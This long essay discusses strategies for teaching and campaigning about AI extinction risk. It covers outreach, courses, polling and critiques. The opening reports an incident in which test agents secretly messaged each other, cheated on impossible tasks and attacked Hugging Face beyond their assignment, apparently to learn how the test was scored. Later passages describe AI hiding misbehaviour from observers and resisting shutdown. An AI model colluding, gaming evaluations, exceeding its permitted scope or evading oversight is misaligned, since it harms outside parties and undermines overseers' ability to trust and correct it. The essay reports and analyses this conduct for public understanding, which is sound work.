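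The incident took place in July 2026, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a test of hacking skills. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to message each other. Some had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company, although agents recognised that this went beyond their assignment. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

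Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which were often unreliable. The numbers are therefore approximate, but the basic facts are enough for a conversation. They show that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers never intended, and can cooperate in large numbers to do it, but not that agents were trying to harm people or take power. Someone who tells Ruth that the machines have rebelled is exaggerating, and she may find that out with one search.

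The change between the two rounds supports the idea that people need an example. It also counts somewhat against the theory about fear of death, because if that fear were the main obstacle, a more believable threat should have put people off. But the groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear one script or the other. It also made other changes to the script. In August it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't think it was true of them, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped, as could a different set of participants.

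Whether the order matters is even less certain. Engagious expected from the start that discussing present problems would give a speaker the credibility to discuss future ones, and it reports no group that heard the same material in reverse order. A speaker who opened with Hugging Face might do just as well.

In the July results, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner for testing or incident reports may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could end the human race. But ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, and none of the six policies would do that. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that companies would obey. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States placed on itself, though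 most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### Is it bait and switch?

Suppose Ruth joins a group because she is worried about her grandson's chatbot. Six months later she learns that its founders mainly fear extinction and chose to focus on children because that topic scored well in a test. She could reasonably feel used. One commenter on the founder's post thinks the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong, and would not join a movement devoted to them but would join one about harms that are visible now. If a group recruited such people and then changed the subject, they would leave, with good reason.

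Defenders of the approach reply that it is honest, because the harms are all real and share causes. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who describes the issues of jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as "symptoms". McCoy sees the underlying problem as unaccountable billionaire investors and executives concentrating enormous power in their companies. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that talks to the public about extinction, told the magazine that extinction was his own main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

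A Transformer reader objected that loss of control isn't an extension of job losses, because it involves an AI acting against the people in charge of it. The objection is right about jobs. An AI that does exactly what an employer wants can still put people out of work, and might do so faster than an unreliable one. Harms to children are more closely connected to loss of control. A company that can't stop its chatbot from encouraging a teenager's despair has failed to make a system behave as intended, and people who fear extinction worry about the same kind of failure in a far more capable system. The founder similarly argues that a parent who learns why nobody can make these products reliably safe for children has begun to understand the larger problem.

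Campaigners face a difficult choice because the theme that came first in the American ranking has the weaker connection to extinction. A speaker can still move honestly from jobs to extinction by pointing out that the same companies are racing to replace human work and to build superintelligence, with few outside checks. But this argument is about who holds power, and a listener could accept all of it without believing that an AI might ever act on its own.

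Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about suicides will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. The founder cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. It followed the death of a girl, Molly Russell, and grew into a broad system of regulation that ministers keep extending. California passed a law on companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks in the same 2025 session. This shows that the two kinds of law can coexist, but not that one led to the other. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots, which might protect Ruth's grandson but would do nothing about superintelligence.

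Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would have to draw on fears about jobs and other causes, which would bring in people with very different motives. He told Transformer that extinction might then drop off the agenda altogether. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that campaigners should build on their first successes and present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. Presenting harms this way from the first day would also be campaigners' best protection against the charge of bait and switch, since recruits would know the wider aim and could decide whether to stay.

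Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI disagrees that talk of extinction has to wait. He writes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that people who advised his organisation to focus on current issues "were wrong". ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 backed a campaign that names extinction and superintelligence. The founder accepts this and calls such work critical, but thinks the wider public needs a different opening. The two positions are compatible because a lawmaker in a private briefing has time to ask questions and a stranger reading a leaflet does not. A friend's conversation with Ruth is more like the briefing. The friend can begin with the grandson's chatbot, describe what happened at Hugging Face, and say the same evening that she most fears a system nobody can switch off.

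## The case for teaching fewer people in more depth

Someone who spends an evening talking with a friend can explain why an AI system might resist the people running it and notice when the friend has misunderstood, which a poster can't do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore thinks people who warn others about AI should aim for real understanding, even if they reach fewer people. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, an essay published on his blog Cold Takes in about January 2023, he asks them to leave their audience able to hold "a reasonable position in a detailed back-and-forth". Teachers, courses and reading groups suit that goal better than advertisements.

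### Messages that may speed up a race

Karnofsky describes someone who wants to convince a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it too quickly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger unless they believe AI could become that powerful, so the conversation starts there. But the power is also easier to understand than the danger. The friend accepts that part, doesn't take in the rest, and sets out to make sure that the right people or the right country build powerful AI first.

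Karnofsky calls this the competition frame, in which the main question is who gets there first, and contrasts it with the caution frame, in which the main question is whether a rush will make everyone lose. He sees some truth in both, but expects people to overrate the competition frame because it is simpler. He says he has watched this happen several times but gives no examples.

Karnofsky worries most about governments, especially national security officials, and the evidence from 2026 suggests he was right to single them out. Only 8% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly, but President Trump resisted a slowdown for fear of China. Ruth couldn't join the race to build AI, but an official, an investor or a talented engineer could. Someone giving a talk to people like these therefore has more reason to follow Karnofsky's advice than someone chatting to a neighbour.

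Karnofsky also dislikes the bare message that AI is dangerous, because people who don't know why it might be dangerous may relax too early. He imagines a series of alarming incidents, after which developers train their systems to stop misbehaving. The incidents become rarer and the public concludes that the problem is solved, but the training may have taught the systems to misbehave only when nobody would notice. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked unusually clean during his sport's crackdown on drugs but turned out to be very good at hiding his drug use.

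This is a problem for campaigners who rely on the Hugging Face incident, because a listener who remembers only that AI agents attacked a company will be reassured by a year without attacks. Someone who has understood the argument will still ask how the developers know that the agents have changed.

The messages Karnofsky wants people to spread include these:

- An AI with goals of its own could harm everyone, including the people who built it.
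- An AI could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so evidence of safety can mislead.
- Developers should have to show that a powerful system is safe before they release it.

Telling AI builders that they endanger themselves gives them no reason to hurry. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a fairly safe slogan by that standard, because it says that nobody wins by building it, and the book explains why. Karnofsky would like "AI development should be illegal!" much less. He thinks shouting it could do more harm than good, if only because people would associate the subject with being annoying.

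Some people go further and argue that warnings about AI have already done net harm by drawing investment into it. Karnofsky disagrees. He thinks that without the warnings, the world might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been preparing for it. Neither side can show what would have happened otherwise.

### How ideas change as they spread

Before AI was a popular subject, effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, had a related worry that complicated ideas get distorted as they spread. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) compares this to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. A channel has high fidelity if the idea arrives intact. Vaughan judges this by how many ideas the channel can carry, how much depth it allows, how much feedback the speaker gets, and whether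 the setting makes people willing to change their minds. A long conversation in person does well by these criteria, while a political argument on Twitter fails all four.

Vaughan's example is "earning to give", the idea that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their income. The full argument depends partly on who would otherwise have taken the job, and one philosopher needed 15 pages to set it out. A newspaper headline reduced it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan feared that people would reject the crude version and never consider the better one. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* therefore recommends making people better disposed towards its ideas as well as more aware of them.

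A rough calculation shows why the reasons for a conclusion are more easily lost in retelling than the conclusion itself. The core argument about AI risk has at least three steps: developers can't check a system's goals, almost any goal gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and a capable enough system might succeed. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of surviving each retelling. The chance that all three survive is 0.8³, or about 51%, after one retelling and 0.8⁹, or about 13%, after three. If the conclusion "AI could kill us all" has a 95% chance of surviving each retelling, it has about an 86% chance of surviving three. The percentages are invented, but they show how many people could end up worried about AI with little understanding of why.

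Information is lost when people retell it, so this argument is weaker against mass communication than it first looks. Someone who forwards a two-hour podcast passes on an exact copy, and a million people can hear the same three steps. Teaching doesn't prevent errors either. AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), a set of slides for training librarians, gives 13 December 2027 as the date when forecasters expect the first artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system about as intelligent as a typical person. The slide links to a forecast about "weakly general" AI, a lower bar, so the qualifier seems to have been lost before the information reached the librarians who will pass it on.

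### Too slow and too small?

However, there may not be time to teach this way. The same slides list predictions of human-level AI from the heads of three leading companies, and two of those predictions are for 2027 and 2028. A 14-year-old who has a lesson on AI risk today won't be able to vote by then. Gates thinks extra money for campaigns would help within weeks, so he presumably wouldn't spend it on a syllabus.

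Reading groups could in theory spread quickly if their members started new ones. Suppose a group of eight lasts three months and two of its members then each start another group of eight. If every group did this, about 33,000 people would have taken part after three years. That would be a lot of well-informed people, but far too few to make AI a top priority for a country's voters, and most real groups don't produce two more.

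Teaching a few people in depth can work faster when those people have power. Ishual's briefings of Canadian parliamentarians, at half an hour each, were closer to lessons than to advertisements. Teachers and librarians also pass on what they learn. Organisations can use different methods for different people. In July 2026, for example, BlueDot Impact, which runs some of the best-known courses on AI safety, published a staff member's list of communications projects for creators and funders to take up.

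### Courses and reading groups

According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the organisation grew out of reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, and has now trained more than 10,000 people, some of them in biosecurity. In a typical course, about eight people read for two or three hours a week and then discuss the material with a facilitator for two hours.

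BlueDot mainly wants to recruit people to work on the problem. In April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of applicants to its 25-hour introductory strategy course and looking for people who would act on it within six months. Ruth probably wouldn't get in, but the materials are free online, and she could take BlueDot's two-hour beginners' course on her own without any technical background.

Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67% of participants in BlueDot's course attended the eighth session, 50% submitted a final project, and 28% submitted one that the judges rated highly. Participants learned the technical methods very well, but they commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. Karnofsky's advice assumes that people who study the subject properly will understand the important part, but some participants did not, even after a course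 lasting several months.

The Center for AI Safety's textbook, by its director Dan Hendrycks, is also free to read, and the Center offers a three-module version on Coursera. Smith (2025) reports in *AI Safety & Society Textbook* that more than 500 students had taken the Center's online course by June 2025. The course also ran from November 2025 to early January 2026, with four further weeks for projects. The Center doesn't appear to have published a completion rate.

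Universities have their own student groups. MAIA, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs a summer programme, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), that lasts eight weeks and sets no work between meetings. In *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*, a student at George Washington University described taking a BlueDot course, leading public workshops as an intern, and then founding a group on campus. Teaching is supposed to spread this way, as students go on to teach others, but one enthusiastic student doesn't show how often that happens.

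### Schools

School programmes about AI are much larger. Day of AI, which works with an MIT initiative called RAISE, says the two trained more than 75,000 teachers and reached about 3.5 million students in 2025. That is roughly 47 students per teacher, which answers the objection that teaching can reach only a few people.

However, "AI safety" in a school usually means using AI safely. The Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind created Experience AI, a free programme for pupils aged 11 to 14. Its safety module covers topics such as misinformation, data privacy and responsible use, according to Teachwire's *Technology & Innovation*. In England, PSHE Association's *Understanding AI* covers topics such as chatbots and deepfakes, to help schools meet official guidance that took effect in September 2026. These lessons are sensible, but pupils won't learn from them why anyone worries about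 losing control of AI. A volunteer who offers a school "a lesson on AI safety" should explain which kind they mean.

A few teachers cover the subject. Michaelsen (2025), in *Lesson Plan*, starts from a newspaper report in which experts said AI companies should calculate the risk of losing control of their systems. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists worked out the odds that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The comparison lets pupils argue about how small such a risk would have to be before anyone should go ahead.

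### What a non-expert can do

The easiest project is probably a reading group, because other people have already written the syllabus. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, offers a free textbook, guides for facilitators and help for anyone starting a course. One local organiser's *Course Intake Form* describes a simple course using BlueDot's materials. People meet in person for two hours a week over five weeks and prepare for three hours before each meeting. MAIA's format suggests that a group can manage without homework, so friends who won't prepare can read together at the start of each meeting. It is worth inviting a few extra people, because a group that starts with eight will end with about five if attendance falls as it did at BlueDot.

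Someone who would rather give a single talk could approach a library. The AI Safety Awareness Project has run more than 50 workshops for over 1,000 library visitors in the United States, or about 20 people at a time. Seattle Public Library's *Understanding AI for Older Adults* (2025) advertised hour-long sessions that Ruth could have attended with no knowledge of AI. The AI Safety Awareness Project also recruits volunteers who know nothing about AI to lead discussions, and gives them slides and training. They are asked to keep the conversation balanced, not to pretend to be experts.

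Librarians may be worth briefing because visitors already bring them questions. The project's training session covers bias, privacy and energy use as well as loss of control, and prepares librarians to respond to "AI is just hype" and "Can we just turn off AI?" A good short answer to the second is that people can switch off today's systems if they notice a problem in time, but a more capable future system might hide the problem or prevent the shutdown. Anyone who can give that answer and explain why some experts find it unconvincing is ready to talk to a librarian or a teacher.

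### Does teaching change what people think or do?

No one appears to have published a randomised study of whether a course on AI safety changes its students' beliefs or behaviour. Organisers of one series of training events offered to share before-and-after data on attitudes, but only privately. School programmes mostly report what participants say about themselves. In the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Experience AI*, for example, 93% of educators said their training had increased their knowledge, which is encouraging but doesn't measure what they know.

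The nearest thing to an evaluation is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, which followed the careers of 342 people offered places. When they were accepted, 18 were working on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 were doing so roughly full time. Some of this increase could be due to ChatGPT's release during that time, which brought money and attention to the field. BlueDot credits the course with only 20 of the additional 105, people who had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied. At about £440 a student, that comes to roughly £7,500 for each new worker. But even those 20 might have changed their minds without the course, and career data don't show how teaching affects someone like Ruth, who will never work on AI.

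We have to look to a different subject for a careful test of how teaching affects behaviour. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 philosophy students at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a ten-page article arguing that eating meat is wrong and discussed it for 50 minutes. The others did the same with an article about giving to charity. Assignment was close to random in the first term but less so in the second. Before the study, Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change in what students bought, while his co-authors expected a substantial one.

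About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained campus receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 51.6% to 45.3% in the meat group and went from 51.6% to 51.9% in the charity group. The meat lesson therefore reduced the share by an estimated 6.6 percentage points.

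However, among students who used a free $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, the same share of each group, 10%, bought a meal without meat or fish. The charity lesson may have backfired, since students who read the case against luxuries were slightly less inclined to give them up than those who didn't.

A follow-up study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), gave the main result more support. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer found that meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases among students who had the lesson, but didn't fall in a comparison group. The earlier study had used only vegetarian instructors for the meat lesson, but many in the follow-up were not vegetarian, and their students cut down too. But the receipts came from only 113 of the 730 students who had the lesson, and the decline was clearest among those who also watched footage from factory farms.

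The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe another experiment, with 215 students in ten economics classes. Half the classes heard about meat's effects on the climate and on health, and the other half heard about economic inequality. In the classes on meat, the share of students' meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

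These studies make it plausible that a lesson on AI could change opinions, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that it would change behaviour, because a student who is convinced about meat can act on it at lunch, whereas one who is convinced about AI has no equally obvious choice to make. Philosophers who write about factory farming also mostly agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat, while AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction, so a good lesson on AI might make some students more worried and others less. The meat lesson was also short, so it supports giving one good class but doesn't show that a 25-hour course would do more.

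Raising concern does not require depth either. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. Some participants probably gave the answer they thought the researcher wanted, which would inflate that figure. The figure also measures only concern, whereas Karnofsky wants people to understand the argument, and three minutes is barely enough time to state it.

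### Teaching or campaigning?

A speaker at a public meeting can ask the audience to support a ban on superintelligence. A teacher has authority over pupils, who are young and can't leave, and most parents would object if the teacher used a lesson to recruit them. Teachers can still state as fact that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that developers train AI systems instead of writing out their goals, and that prominent experts disagree about the risk of extinction. They can leave pupils to argue about whether extinction is likely and what governments should do about it.

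A 50-minute lesson for pupils of about 16 could use arguments like these:

| Question | Reason to worry | Reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers tell what goals a system has? | A system with the wrong goals could still pass their tests. | They can also watch how it behaves in use, and their methods may improve. |
| Would it resist being switched off? | It can't achieve its goal once it is off. | It may remain a tool with no goals of its own. |
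| Could it succeed? | It might be better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. | People control its electricity and computers, and could use other AIs to watch it. |
| Should governments stop companies from building superintelligence? | After a mistake it may be too late. | A halt could delay cures, and less careful countries might ignore it. |

Pupils first write down what they think and why, anonymously. The teacher then spends ten minutes explaining how developers train AI and what happened at Hugging Face. Half the class argues from one column and half from the other, and they swap after ten minutes. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week*, a four-day residential course for 24 people in 2026, also used debates with assigned positions. At the end, each pupil writes the best argument against their own view. The teacher can mark this without rewarding either side, and unlike a show of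 hands on whether AI is frightening, it tests understanding.

Pupils will probably ask what the teacher thinks. In the second meat study, 31% of students who were told their instructor was vegetarian pledged to avoid meat for a day, compared with 20% of those told their instructor was not. The instructors chose whether to tell their classes, so other differences between them may explain the gap, but the result is still a good reason for teachers to hold back their own view until the class has finished debating.

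The pledges also show a risk of asking for action in class. Students could pledge anonymously, but one announced a pledge to the class, which seemed to encourage others. The share who pledged ranged from 5% in one class to 79% in another. A petition on superintelligence would put pupils under the same pressure. Campaigners invited to speak at a school should tell the teacher which organisation they belong to, and should not bring a petition.

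## The case against popular campaigns about AI extinction

Critics of popular campaigns about AI extinction include people who think AI is dangerous in other ways. They say the campaigns distract from harms AI already causes, rest on speculation, frighten people into giving up, and risk turning AI into a partisan issue.

### Distraction from present harms

Soon after the 2023 extinction statement, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued in the magazine Undark that warnings about extinction distract from other harms of AI. He thought most of the signatories were sincere, but that a public preoccupied with extinction would suit AI companies. Dealing with biased systems, surveillance and lost jobs takes staff and money, whereas he predicted that reducing the risk of extinction would mean vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. He argued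 that the warnings also advertise AI, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful. Businesses then fear falling behind, and governments fear losing to China, which also worries Karnofsky. Calo accepted that people could attend to both kinds of harm, but said that in practice "money and attention are finite".

If worry about AI were limited in the same way, reading about extinction would make people less worried about bias or jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

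One group in each experiment saw the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The stories were based on real ones, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in the writing wouldn't affect the results.

Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. This question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment Hoes and Gilardi asked separately about each outcome's impact and its likelihood within ten years. The third experiment used all three measures. The table shows how the ratings of people who saw the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

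| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
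| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so about three or four would have passed that threshold by chance even if the headlines did nothing. To account for this, they adjusted their P values upward.

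The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower any rating of present harms, and in the first experiment one of these ratings rose. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, although they rated the impact of the two about equally.

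Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The third experiment didn't reproduce it, and its results are consistent with a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. The earlier fall could have been chance. The results might also differ because, in the second experiment, half of the participants were British, or because all participants there rated one statement per category instead of several.

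The experiments tested a single exposure to five headlines, so the effect of reading such headlines every day for a year could differ. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas editors and foundations have to divide limited space and money. Hoes was cautious about the conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

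Evidence about institutions is less direct. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of talk about extinction, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Days later, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But at the British government's AI summit that November, three of the four sessions on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. Attention to immediate concerns had not fallen, and in some cases had grown.

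The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to believe the distraction argument but has publicly said he was wrong. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety have benefited from each other since the executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. However, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

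The public, at least, hasn't stopped caring about present harms as AI extinction has become a regular news topic. Ortutay and Sanders reported that in September 2026 Americans were about as likely to want the government to prioritise protecting workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the past year.

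A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that talk of present harms could still reduce concern about extinction, even if talk of extinction doesn't reduce concern about present harms. That matters for Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to start with jobs and children.

### Weak grounds

The second complaint is that nobody knows enough about the risk of extinction to press it on the public. In January 2024, newspapers reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey of 2,778 researchers by the organisation AI Impacts, in which half the respondents put the probability of extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several objections:

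- Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. Some questions told respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist.
- Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen.
- Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face said the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to answer.

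AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people, so only about one in seven replied. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answered that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. The survey is useful for that, but Dietterich doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and combining thousands of guesses doesn't produce such an analysis. A campaigner can fairly say that half the researchers who replied put the chance at 5% or more, but not that scientists have calculated a 5% risk.

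The editors of *Nature* went further in 2023, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to them, makes the usual argument that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence it takes to justify looking into it. Few people would board a plane if its engineers put the chance of a crash at 1%, even if that figure was a guess. Dietterich could accept this argument, since he wants funding for research into each risk and benefit. However, a good reason to fund research doesn't automatically justify a cinema advertisement, because its audience can't check the reasoning and sees little of the uncertainty.

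Some of the older criticism is out of date. Calo wrote in 2023 that there was no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got around some of the barriers between them without any apparent hostility. Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, accepts in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that AIs could plausibly break out of their containers and says this is already happening, but still calls it unhelpful to extrapolate to a rogue AI that designs and spreads a virus. Campaigners therefore have evidence for the early steps of their argument, but the last step is still a prediction.

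Members of the public who rejected the 2023 statement mostly had other reasons. That year, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with it and why, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed by theme, allowing more than one theme per explanation. Thirty-six per cent said other problems mattered more, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said AI wasn't a threat yet. About 9% thought people would stay in control, and the same share mentioned AI's benefits. Only 3% dismissed the danger as science fiction.

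Many of them objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but people can object to it and still want the government to act on AI. Respondents below the median age were more likely than older ones to say that other problems mattered more (43% against 28%), and many people mentioned climate change. Those who answered "not yet" often seemed to think it obvious that there was no need to worry yet about a system too weak to cause extinction. One respondent couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably. Their conclusion follows only if AI won't become dangerous soon, or if people will have time to respond when it does.

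Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from an online panel and didn't weight the sample to match the country's population. It also warned that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing. People who doubt the danger in 2026 may also have different reasons, since the claim that AI isn't dangerous yet is harder to defend after the attack on Hugging Face.

### An alternative that takes AI seriously

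Someone can expect AI to transform society and still think that extinction campaigns emphasise the wrong thing. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out a position of this kind in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a research organisation called STABL. Their position builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species.

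Kapoor and colleagues classify people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects on society. Many heads of AI companies expect superintelligence to remove those obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Others, at the opposite extreme, treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they want to know whether the trials can safely be made faster.

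They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects. They also take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and have begun tests for it that they plan to repeat regularly with better models. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

For protection, they want a broad set of defences. Alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, is only one of them, and they call resilience the most neglected. The hospital where Ruth used to work is safer if it can keep treating patients while its computers are down, whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI. A campaign that calls only for a halt to superintelligence gives Ruth no reason to ask whether the hospital can do this.

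Campaigners can reply that resilience might not be enough against a system better than people at planning and hacking. Some obstacles, such as the requirement that drug companies wait for trials, also slow down only those who respect them, and the Hugging Face agents acted without waiting for permission. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. People can therefore consistently support both a slowdown and better defences. The disagreement is about which needs public pressure more, and the answer depends largely on how fast and how completely a superintelligence could get past human institutions.

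### Fear and fatalism

Suppose Ruth's friend convinces her that AI may kill everyone, and Ruth decides she would rather not think about it because she can't prevent it. The friend has raised Ruth's concern but made her unhappier and less likely to act. Butterick similarly complains that science-fiction scenarios are "primarily a vessel for fear" and don't help people find realistic changes in policy.

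Health campaigners face a similar problem. Frightened smokers can act on a warning if they know how to quit, but those who think it is too late may avoid the subject. Warnings about AI, like those about climate change, are harder to act on because no one can remove the danger alone.

In Rethink Priorities' 2023 study, a few people said they disliked the gloom about AI. One thought there was too much of it and that whatever AI becomes is inevitable. That person was fatalistic but not frightened, so fatalism doesn't always come from alarming messages. But the study recorded people's reasons only once, so it can't show how repeated warnings affect someone who believes them.

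Polling from September 2026 gives some indirect evidence against widespread despair. Besides the 73% who were concerned about human survival, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. At least 59% therefore held both views (73 + 86 − 100 = 59). People who had given up would have little reason to want standards. But supporting a policy in a poll doesn't show that someone expects it to work or would do anything to bring it about.

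The same polls suggest why people might despair later. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and according to Labow, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. People who fear a technology and trust nobody to control it could easily conclude that the outcome is out of their hands. To find out whether campaigns lead people to that conclusion, researchers would have to ask them whether they think anything can be done, both after a message and again weeks later. Even if most people cope well, some anxious people may not, and it is harder to adjust a cinema advertisement to a viewer's distress than it is for a friend to change the subject when Ruth looks upset.

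### Becoming a party issue

Voters often take their opinions on unfamiliar subjects from their own party's leaders, which is partly how climate change became a party issue in the United States. If one party adopts the campaign against superintelligence, supporters of the other may reject it without considering the argument. This would be a serious problem for campaigners who want an international agreement, because the United States needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

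In 2023, YouGov found that conservatives were 3 percentage points more likely than liberals to be concerned about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 liberals were 17 points more likely to be concerned. If the two groups were the same size, their average concern would have risen from 43.5% to 52.5%. A campaigner who looked only at the average would see a success, although all of the increase was among liberals. In September 2026, 45% of independents told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious, a share between those of Democrats and Republicans.

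Other polls from that month show much less division. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Neither party had a large lead on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead among voters in a New York Times/Siena poll.

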